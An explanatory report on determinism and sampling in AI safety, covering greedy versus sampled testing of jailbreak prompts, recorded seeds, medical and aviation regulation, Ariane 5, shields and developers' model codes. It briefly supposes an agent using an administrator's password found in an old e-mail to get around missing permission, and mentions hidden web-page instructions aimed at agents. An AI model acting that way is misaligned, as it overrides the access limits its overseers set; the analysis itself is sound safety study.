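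Another comparison concerns emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Twelve open models were tested on recognising sentiment or sarcasm in reviews and Reddit comments after seeing four or eight examples. For most models, a majority vote among 16 sampled answers was 8 to 22 percentage points more accurate than a single greedy answer. Llama 3 70B, one of the largest, gained only about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm. If these figures are right, a small model may appear to lack an ability partly because testers asked it only once.

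Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one but greedy decoding misses it. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. But if each sample is right 40% of the time and the wrong ones all agree, the majority is right 27% of the time. Consistent with this, the paper reports little gain where a model's answers were nearly all the same or completely scattered, and the most gain in between. A company could save money by drawing extra answers only when the first few disagree.

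To study instruction following, the researchers asked models to summarise news articles in a given length and style, mentioning particular things. With greedy decoding, Llama 3 met all the requirements 48% of the time and Mixtral 8×22B 49%. When a program sampled eight summaries and kept the best, the success rates rose to 64% and 68%. However, the program chose the best summary using the same scores that determined success, and one of these compared it with a summary written by a person, which a news site using the model would not have. The paper's text also gives the improvement as at most 13 points, but its table shows 19 for Mixtral.

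The reasoning results cover two sets of school mathematics problems and a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. When a model gave 16 sampled answers to a question, it got credit if any of them was right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill scored 67% with greedy decoding and 82% with 16 samples. Llama 3.1 8B went from 62% to 73%, and Mixtral 8×7B from 64% to 72%. Under this rule, someone who answered each yes-or-no question by tossing a coin 16 times would score more than 99.99%. The rule can show that a model sometimes solves a hard mathematics problem, but it doesn't help a user choose among 16 conflicting answers.

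All these experiments compare at least eight answers with one, so they can't separate the benefit of randomness from the benefit of extra attempts. That would require comparing one sampled answer with one greedy answer. Generating 16 answers also takes about 16 times as much computing as generating one.

### Harmful answers that a single test misses

The argument about safety is stronger because it follows from simple probability. Suppose that 1% of a model's sampled answers to a certain prompt are harmful, but its greedy answer is harmless. A tester who uses greedy decoding will never see a harmful answer, however often they repeat the test. A tester who draws *k* samples will see at least one with probability 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is 15% for 16 samples and 63% for 100. A 95% chance requires 299 samples.

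*Stochastic CHAOS* gives figures for seven models on prompts designed to make them break their safety rules. With sampling, a prompt counted as a failure if any of eight answers was harmful. Four of the models are enough to show the pattern:

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of eight samples harmful | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 25 |
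| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 |

The researchers calculate that greedy testing misses 20% of the risk for Phi-2 and 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and conclude that it misses a larger share for more capable models. But the difference between the two tests is almost the same for Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek, so the missed share rises mainly because greedy failures become rarer. DeepSeek is the safest of the four on both tests, so the missed share alone is misleading.

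How misleading a greedy test is depends on how the company will run the model. If the company also uses greedy decoding, and its server repeats answers exactly, a user who types the tested prompt will get the same harmless answer as the tester. If the company uses sampling, and the prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, about 100 of every 10,000 people who send it will get one. Testers should use the same settings as the finished product.

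A server that uses greedy decoding but whose outputs aren't exactly repeatable could also mislead testers. If a harmless and a harmful continuation are almost equally likely, a tester may see the harmless one when the server is quiet and a user may see the harmful one when it is busy. Batch-invariant software would prevent this, a safety benefit that critics of determinism overlook.

For testers who switch to sampling, trying more prompts is at least as good as repeating each one for discovering that a problem exists, as long as the prompts resemble those that users will send. Suppose they can collect 1,000 answers, and one prompt in 100 always leads to harm while the rest never do. If they try 100 prompts ten times each, they have a 63% chance of finding a harmful one, but if they try 1,000 different prompts once each, they are almost certain to find one. If instead every prompt leads to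 harm 1% of the time, the two plans work equally well. Repeating a prompt is useful for measuring how often that prompt fails.

### Sampling with a recorded seed

*Stochastic CHAOS* includes "no sampling" among the requirements for bitwise determinism, which makes exact repetition and greedy decoding sound the same. Qin and colleagues use a more helpful definition, in which a server is deterministic if the same prompt and the same starting state of the random-number generator always give the same result. A server that samples can meet this definition if it records the seed for each request.

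To repeat an answer, a program needs the same probabilities as well as the same seed. Suppose that the first token in the list covers the range from 0 to 0.6 and the generator returns 0.60005, so the program picks the second token. If rounding on a busier server moved the boundary to 0.6001, the same seed would pick the first token instead. Real rounding errors are usually much smaller than this, but a long answer involves thousands of draws, which gives them many chances to change a token.

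Zhao and colleagues tested recorded seeds together with their fixed-size batches. They gave 32 prompts to each of three large models at a temperature of 0.6, first one at a time and then all together, using the same seed. Both the tokens and their probabilities matched exactly. The answers were at most eight tokens long, but the researchers also prove that the method works for answers of any length on a fixed set-up. Their system attaches the random numbers to each request, so a request keeps its numbers when it moves to another place in the batch.

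Customers of such a service would still see varied answers, because each request would get a new seed. An engineer could look up the seed and regenerate any answer exactly, provided the company had also kept the prompt, the settings and a working copy of the same model, software and type of GPU.

The same method makes voting repeatable. A program that draws 16 answers from 16 recorded seeds and returns the most common one will give the same answer whenever it reuses those seeds. Engineers can therefore get all the gains that *Stochastic CHAOS* attributes to sampling from a system whose every output they can reproduce. The paper also recommends "fixed random seeds" for evaluations. A developer can accept both its evidence against relying on one greedy answer and Thinking Machines Lab's evidence for being able to repeat an answer. Exact replay slows the server, however, so developers have to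 decide whether the benefit justifies the delay.

Testing a model with a recorded seed makes its score repeatable, but the score may still be lucky, and a company could try many seeds and publish the best score. Reporting the average and spread of scores over several seeds would avoid this.

Replaying a seed is also weak evidence that a repair has worked. Suppose seed 37 led to a harmful answer, and engineers retrain the model. Retraining changes the probabilities throughout the answer, so seed 37 will now probably produce a different one. If the model still gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the engineers have about a 99% chance of seeing a harmless answer and wrongly concluding that they fixed the problem. They need to test many seeds again. Exact replay is better evidence of a repair in ordinary software, where a programmer can change one faulty line and leave the rest alone.

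### Faults that repeat

*Stochastic CHAOS* warns that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has discovered it. An oddly worded request that always gets past a model's safety training under greedy decoding might work only one time in 20 if the model samples its words instead.

If sampling cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, it helps little against an attacker who can keep trying, since 20 attempts will be enough on average. It helps more if the attacker has only one chance, such as when someone hides an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will visit only once. But there are also pages where a greedy agent would always ignore the instruction and a sampling agent would obey it 5% of the time, so sampling doesn't make a system safer overall.

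Engineers can investigate a fault more easily if it repeats, because they can run the failure again while recording the model's internal calculations, or delete one sentence of the prompt at a time to see which one matters. Each change takes one run to check with a greedy, exactly repeatable model, but if a fault appears one time in 20, engineers would need 59 harmless runs after each change to be 95% confident that the failure rate had fallen.

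If a company draws a new seed for each request and stores it where users can't see it, its engineers can replay any answer in the log, but an attacker can't predict which answer the server will give. Secret seeds don't protect against prompts that lead to harm with almost every seed. To stop those, the company has to change the model or put a separate check between the model and the user.

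## Deterministic software in regulated and deployed systems

Medical devices, aircraft and rockets relied on software long before language models existed, and regulators had to decide how much determinism to ask for. The safety records of these systems are only indirect evidence about an AGI, which could attempt almost any intellectual task. A heart monitor, for example, does one job in surroundings its makers can largely describe.

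### "Locked" algorithms in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many programs that diagnose or treat disease before companies can sell them. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, calls an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use.

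A program can meet one of these conditions without the other. A language model that samples its words doesn't change with use once training ends, but it can give different answers to the same question. A program that retrains itself every night on new scans may give the same answer for the same scan all day, then a different one next week. The definition doesn't require hand-written rules, since the FDA's examples of locked algorithms include complex classifiers as well as look-up tables.

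Locked algorithms are preferred because the review happens before the sale. Suppose a company's program finds 90% of the cancers in a test on 10,000 mammograms. That figure applies in hospitals only if they run the same program. The FDA pointed out that an adaptive algorithm's output may later differ from that of the version the agency cleared.

FDA acknowledged that locking also has a drawback, because a program that never changes can't learn from its use on patients. Under the existing rules, a company would need a new review for any change that significantly affected performance. FDA had typically authorised only locked algorithms, but it wanted a way to let programs improve.

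### Approving changes in advance

The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes and the agency approves them along with the device. According to the law firm Covington's summary of FDA policy, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), such plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them.

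A plan lists the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their risks and benefits. For example, a company whose program examines photographs of moles might plan to retrain it each year on more photographs. The protocol could require the company to keep the old version unless the new one finds at least 92% of the melanomas in a fixed test set. The company needs no new review if it follows the plan, but probably needs one if it departs from it.

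FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers devices ranging from mostly locked ones, which change once a year or less, to ones that adapt continuously. The agency will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that companies limit how far these changes can go. A device may also change differently in each hospital if its change control plan explains why. The current version of the guidance (2025) keeps the same three parts.

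These rules require evidence that changes stay within tested limits. They do not require determinism, but companies were slow to use the freedom to adapt their software. When the FDA published its 2024 guidance, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the market were still locked.

The safety record of these devices doesn't show that determinism makes them safer, because an authorised device also has a narrow purpose, a maker who must keep quality records, and often a doctor who checks its answers. Isolating the effect of determinism would require comparing devices that differed only in that respect, and FDA's approvals were not designed to make that comparison.

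### Generative AI and the "board exam"

Generative AI doesn't fit the old approach well, because it can produce an enormous range of outputs and may answer the same question in different ways. MedTech Dive reported that by September 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. A lawyer told the outlet that companies were concentrating on products outside the agency's remit because nobody wanted to be "the guinea pig". Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, for instance, added a generative feature that gives wellness advice and said that it needed no FDA review. The lack of authorisations therefore doesn't show that FDA found generative devices unsafe.

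In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that it describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the paper's warning that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may be unsuitable for these devices.

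The FDA suggests examining a generative device somewhat as medical boards examine doctors. An initial test would cover the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, communication, safety behaviour (including whether it refers dangerous cases to a person) and performance across different groups of patients. The device might then run in a hospital without affecting treatment, so that researchers could compare its answers with what doctors did. The pass mark could be the performance of a median clinician.

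The comparison with doctors has a weakness. Examiners don't test whether a doctor's diagnosis changes when the patient's name is moved to the end of the notes, because they can assume a good deal about how people think. They can't make the same assumptions about a language model, so its exam would have to cover mistakes that no human candidate would make.

FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Even a deterministic device would need monitoring if it relied on another company's language model, since that company could update the model overnight. Covington notes that FDA wants ideas for detecting such updates, including contracts and technical controls. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* points out that the agency no longer distinguishes between "locked" and "adaptive"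 algorithms in the discussion paper.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators base their requirements on how much damage a failure could do. Failures that could destroy a large airliner must be extremely improbable, which they usually take to mean less than one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't establish this, because even with no failures, it would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, to be 95% confident that the rate was low enough.

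Regulators therefore examine how engineers develop the software. The main standard is *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification* (2011), known as DO-178C, from the US standards body RTCA. It sorts software into five levels by the effect a failure could have, from catastrophic to no effect on safety. At the strictest level, engineers must trace the code to written requirements and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

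Suppose a program raises the landing gear only if the lever is up and the aircraft is off the ground. Three tests are enough for this decision: one with both conditions true, one with only the lever up, and one with only the aircraft off the ground. If the gear rises only in the first test, the tests show that each condition affects the result.

DO-178C does not list determinism among its objectives, but much of the process depends on it. Engineers have to state the correct result of each test in advance, and reviewers check, for example, the longest time a program can take to run. Its predecessor, DO-178B, explicitly required determinism in software tools that replaced manual checks. Such a tool had to give the same output for the same input in the same environment.

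This process suits neural networks poorly, even deterministic ones. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops of multiplication and addition. A handful of tests can run every line, but they reveal little about whether the network recognises a runway in fog. Its ability to do so depends on millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe have responded by distinguishing between systems that have finished learning and those that continue to learn in service. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) treats these as different problems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers only models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval. In November 2025,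 EASA proposed turning this work into formal specifications.

EASA's approach rules out learning in flight for now, but it allows systems to use rules learned from data beforehand. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test whether small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output. For a runway detector, they might specify the altitudes, weather and lighting it must handle, and collect pictures of each. These steps provide evidence that the system's behaviour is bounded, and developers freeze the system so that the evidence still applies when it flies.

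### Why engineers want determinism in machines that move

Car brakes and factory robots act within fractions of a second, so engineers can't always rely on a person to catch a mistake. *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026) lists several ways determinism makes such machines safer, including repeatable tests, fault detection and the ability to combine parts. As in other software, repeatable tests let engineers replay a failure and confirm a repair.

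One way to detect hardware faults is to run the same program on two processors with the same inputs and have a circuit check that their outputs match. If the outputs differ, one of the processors has a fault, perhaps because radiation has flipped a bit in its memory. If the program made random choices independently on each processor, differences would be normal and the check would be useless. The processors could share a pseudo-random seed, but that would make them deterministic again.

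Combining deterministic parts doesn't always produce a deterministic system, because the order of events can affect the result. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator at the same instant as an automatic system orders the car to brake. In ordinary software with several parts running at once, the car's response may depend on which message arrives first, and engineers could test it a thousand times without seeing the dangerous order. If the software always handles simultaneous messages in a fixed order, deterministic parts do form a deterministic system. That system can still be unsafe, but it will be unsafe in the same way each time, so engineers can find the problem.

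### A driving coach that can repeat its mistakes

Prahlad and colleagues tested these ideas with a simulated driving coach, in which a language model monitors a learner's speed and position and can command the car to brake. They built it with Lingua Franca, an open-source framework that gives events a fixed order. Four components represent the coach, the driver, the car and the road. The simulated driver follows a script, and the car responds half a second after the driver makes a decision.

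The program calls the language model every 100 milliseconds. The model outputs a signal meaning "do nothing", "warn the driver" or "take action", followed by a sentence of advice. It uses greedy decoding and has a limit of 30 output tokens.

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the junction, so each call to the model has a deadline. If the model misses it, fixed rules take over and can, for example, make the car brake hard or pull over. The researchers timed each model 300 times and used its slowest time as the deadline. This was 186 milliseconds for a version of Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, 250 for one with 8 billion and 613 for one with 70 billion. At 10 metres per second, a car travels about 6 metres in 613 milliseconds.

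Some answers still missed the deadline. Some misses were to be expected, since even under the same conditions about one run in 300 will be slower than the slowest of 300 earlier runs. Conditions also changed, because the rest of the program was using the computer and the model took longer when the car's movements changed quickly. The fallback matters because a measured maximum, unlike a proven limit, can be exceeded.

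In one test, the car started at 10 metres per second and had to stop at a sign 100 metres away. It failed to stop with the smallest model, which did not give the right instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model did better, and the largest gave fewer instructions and stopped the car closer to the sign. The smallest model also led to unsafe driving in tasks that involved slowing down for a new speed limit or changing lanes.

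The system was deterministic in all these tests, in the sense that the same driver behaviour, model answers and timings always led to the same movement of the car. Determinism made the failure at the stop sign repeatable but did not prevent it. The deadline check did not prevent it either, because it detects late answers and the smallest model gave wrong ones.

The guarantee also holds only if the model gives the same answers at the same times, because the answers and their timing count as inputs. If the model answers 20 milliseconds later on another run and misses its deadline, the car may behave differently. Engineers can replay a recorded run, but the guarantee doesn't let them predict the next one.

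Under the prompt, the model had to act if the car was within 25 metres of the sign and moving faster than 2.5 metres per second. One line of ordinary code could apply that rule without error. The study is therefore better evidence for moving such rules out of the language model than for making the model deterministic. It used a scripted driver and a simple model of a car, so it can't show how the coach would work with a real learner on a real road.

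### Ariane 5 and the trouble with identical copies

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two identical computers for measuring its position and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same deterministic software and failed for the same reason.

*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the report of the inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traces the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. The program converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 4's path never produced a number that large so early in the flight, but Ariane 5 gained sideways speed much faster. The number no longer fit, so the program reported an error and the computer shut down.

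The backup had shut down in the previous 72-millisecond cycle. The failed computer sent diagnostic data, which the main flight computer treated as real measurements. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket turned so sharply that the air tore it apart. The calculation that caused the failure was useful only before lift-off.

Shutting down would have made sense if the hardware had failed at random, because the other computer would probably still have been working. Suppose each computer has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hardware failure during a launch. If the failures are independent, both will fail in only one launch in a million. But if the shared software contains a mistake that one launch in 1,000 triggers, both computers will fail in that launch.

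Random choices elsewhere in the software would not have saved the rocket, because both computers would still have made the same conversion and failed. Redundant copies protect against a design mistake only if they differ in the part that is wrong.

Even separately written programs may share mistakes. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different students write 27 programs from the same specification, then ran each program on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. This was far more than independent mistakes would have produced. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and different people tend to get the same parts wrong.

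When a company runs thousands of copies of one AI model, or uses one copy to check another, the copies tend to share the same errors. Sampling varies their wording and may sometimes let one copy avoid an error that another makes. But if the model learned a wrong drug dose in training, most copies will give that dose and most checkers will approve it. A checker that looks up the dose in a database would be more useful than a second copy with a different seed.

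Determinism helped the Ariane 5 investigators reproduce the chain of events by rerunning the software with data from the actual flight. The same kind of test, using the rocket's planned trajectory, would have exposed the fault before launch, but nobody ran it.

### Putting fixed rules around a learned model

Many developers now combine a learned, stochastic model with fixed rules that accept or reject its outputs.

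*Managing the Stochastic* reports one of the few measured results, from a system that writes code. A language model writes a piece of code, and a fixed program called a guard checks it, for example by running tests. If the code fails, the system adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries again. The system moves to the next step only when the code passes, and it stops after a set number of attempts.

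The study tested this on three coding tasks with 13 small language models of 1.3 billion to 15 billion parameters. Among the models that could follow instructions well enough to take part, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, though a gain that large was not typical, and the system used 1.2 to 2.1 times as much computation. The method works because repeated attempts make success more likely. If each attempt has an independent 60% chance of passing, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three will pass.

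The model's randomness is useful here because a second attempt identical to the first would fail again. The error message also changes the prompt, which could lead even a model using greedy decoding to a new answer. But the guard, like a formal proof, covers only what its developers thought to specify.

Repeatability is easier to measure than safety, and the two are easily confused. *Phionyx*, a paper by the founder of the system it describes, reports that the system's rule layer produced identical control signals in 100 repeated runs. The layer's 46 steps treat the language model's output like a reading from an unreliable sensor. The result confirms that the rules are deterministic, but it doesn't measure how often they stop a harmful answer, and the decision may change if the model's output changes. The paper also estimates that the system has 31% less computing overhead than filtering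 answers afterwards, based on a simulation in which 30% of requests are unsafe.

Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assured Autonomy* that AI systems need stricter constraints as they gain freedom to act. They favour models that draw a random starting point and then transform it with a deterministic equation, rather than models that add fresh noise at every step. Engineers could then build constraints into the equation so that, for example, a delivery plan never sends out more lorries than the company owns.

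Dai and colleagues propose this as a design pattern and don't claim that it performs better. One advantage they give is that engineers can replay the process. But engineers can also replay a model that adds noise at every step if the company records the seed, so the stronger argument for the design is that hard limits may be easier to build into a fixed equation.

### How a shield works

A shield is a rule layer for systems that act repeatedly, such as cars and robots. It checks each action the AI system selects and replaces any that could lead to harm. Unlike a filter that checks only the immediate result, a shield also checks whether the system will still have a safe action available afterwards.

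Engineers often calculate a deterministic shield by treating safety as a game between the system and its surroundings:

1. Mark every state in which harm has occurred, such as a collision.
2. Mark every state from which the surroundings can force the system into a marked state, whatever the system does.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no more states to mark.
4. While the system runs, block any action that could lead to a marked state.

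Suppose a car moving at 10 metres per second can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop. If a wall is 9 metres ahead, the car has not hit anything yet, but no action can prevent a crash, so that state is marked as unsafe. The shield must make the car brake before it reaches that state.

Delays make this harder. If the shield receives its information half a second late, the car may already be 5 metres further on, so the shield has to start braking at 15 metres. With moving obstacles, it has to allow for every position they could have reached in the meantime. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended deterministic shields to handle such delays and tested both deterministic and probabilistic shields for preventing collisions in simulated cars.

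A deterministic shield protects against everything its model allows the surroundings to do, however unlikely. This is reasonable for a wall, but less so for pedestrians, who could step into the road at any moment. A strict shield might make a car crawl past every bus stop. If pedestrians in the model can move quickly enough, the shield may find no safe way to drive down the street.

A probabilistic shield instead blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. Suppose a car approaching a group of pedestrians has a 0.2% risk of a collision if it passes them at full speed, 0.01% if it slows down and 0.001% if it stops. With a limit of 0.05%, the shield blocks full speed but lets the car slow down and continue.

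Limiting the risk of a collision gives a weaker guarantee than banning collisions outright, because small risks add up over many decisions. Designers therefore have to set the limit for a whole journey, or for the life of the car, and they need good estimates of what pedestrians do. They could also combine the two, with an absolute ban on hitting walls and a limit on the risk of hitting pedestrians.

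A probabilistic shield can account for chance without making random choices, just as a deterministic weather program can forecast a 30% chance of rain. The strict shield is too cautious because its world model leaves out probabilities, so adding randomness to its decisions would not fix the problem.

### Rules and judgment in developers' own codes

Developers of general-purpose models can't list every state in advance, though the designer of a shield for a car might try to. They write documents that describe how a model should behave, and they have to choose how much of that behavior to set by rules.

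OpenAI gave its models more room for judgment in October 2026, when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company retired much of the detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The model should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, and the model remains subject to human oversight.

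*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its own models ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

Suppose an AI agent has to install an update but lacks permission, and it finds an administrator's password in an old e-mail. Microsoft's rule clearly requires the agent to stop and report that it could not finish. An agent following OpenAI's approach should probably do the same, but it has to infer this from the intent of the people who set the permissions, who evidently did not want it to have that access.

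Judgment works better when an instruction doesn't anticipate the situation. If a manager asks for a one-page summary of an inspection report, and an urgent warning about a gas leak would make it two lines too long, the manager would want the extra lines. A model that treated the page limit as absolute might leave the warning out. OpenAI and Microsoft differ less than this contrast suggests, since OpenAI keeps firm boundaries and Microsoft's draft is mainly about rules that protect human control.

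Neither document makes a model deterministic or meets the fixed-rule restriction. People write the principles, but the model learns how to apply them from training, and it may learn badly. Microsoft published its draft before using it in training, so it had no results, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model could also break the rule against workarounds without recognising that it had found one. A server that accepted the borrowed password only from the administrator's own computer would enforce the limit whether or not the agent understood it.
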